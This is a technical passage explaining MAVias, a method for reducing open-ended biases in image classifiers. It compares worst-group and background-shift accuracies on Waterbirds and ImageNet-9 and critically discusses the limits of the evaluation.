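The two biases in Multi-Color MNIST and in UrbanCars are still deliberate. MAVias is intended to handle an open-ended set of biases. An image-tagging model with a vocabulary of 4,585 words describes each training image, and a language model picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class. A vision-language model converts these tags into a list of numbers, from which a small extra layer predicts class scores. MAVias adds these scores to the classifier's own during training. If the scores from the irrelevant tags already favor the correct class, the classifier learns little from that image. MAVias discards the extra layer after training.

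On Waterbirds, the irrelevant tags covered the birds' posture as well as the scenery. Waterbirds are often shown flying, while landbirds are usually perched. Posture is part of the cut-out bird, so it predicts the class on either background, and balancing the backgrounds in the test set doesn't remove this cue.

Sarridis and colleagues therefore also scored methods on groups based on tags. They looked for irrelevant tags on which an ordinary model did better than its overall accuracy, then split each class by whether an image had at least one such tag. The first column below shows worst-group accuracy for the usual four groups of bird and background. All the scores in that column except MAVias's come from the same team's VB-Mitigator comparison.

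| Method | Groups by background | Groups by tags |
|---|---|---|
| MAVias | 93.7% | 75.4% |
| JTT | 90.9% | 64.7% |
| DebiAN | 94.7% | 37.5% |
| LfF | 94.4% | 30.0% |

The order of the methods changes, and a score above 94% on the labelled bias goes with scores below 40% on the other groups. But the size of the drop is uncertain. The groups come from MAVias's own tags, which favours MAVias, and the researchers chose training checkpoints for the tag test by overall accuracy. The worst group may also contain only eight images, in which case each image would change the score by 12.5 points. DebiAN scored exactly 37.5% in all five runs, which fits a group of that size, as do LfF's mean and standard deviation.

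Stronger evidence comes from ImageNet-9, which contains ordinary photographs in nine broad classes. In another version of the dataset, each object has a background from a randomly chosen class.

| Method | Original photographs | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.7% | 85.1% |
| LfF | 94.3% | 81.5% |
| JTT | 97.7% | 86.2% |
| DebiAN | 97.9% | 85.6% |
| MAVias | 96.9% | 89.6% |

MAVias gained 4.6 points over ERM on random backgrounds and lost 0.8 on the originals. LfF did worse than ERM on both, as it had in the scene test. JTT and DebiAN gained about a point or less. The random backgrounds test only one kind of bias, so MAVias's gain doesn't show that it removed the other biases it had tagged.
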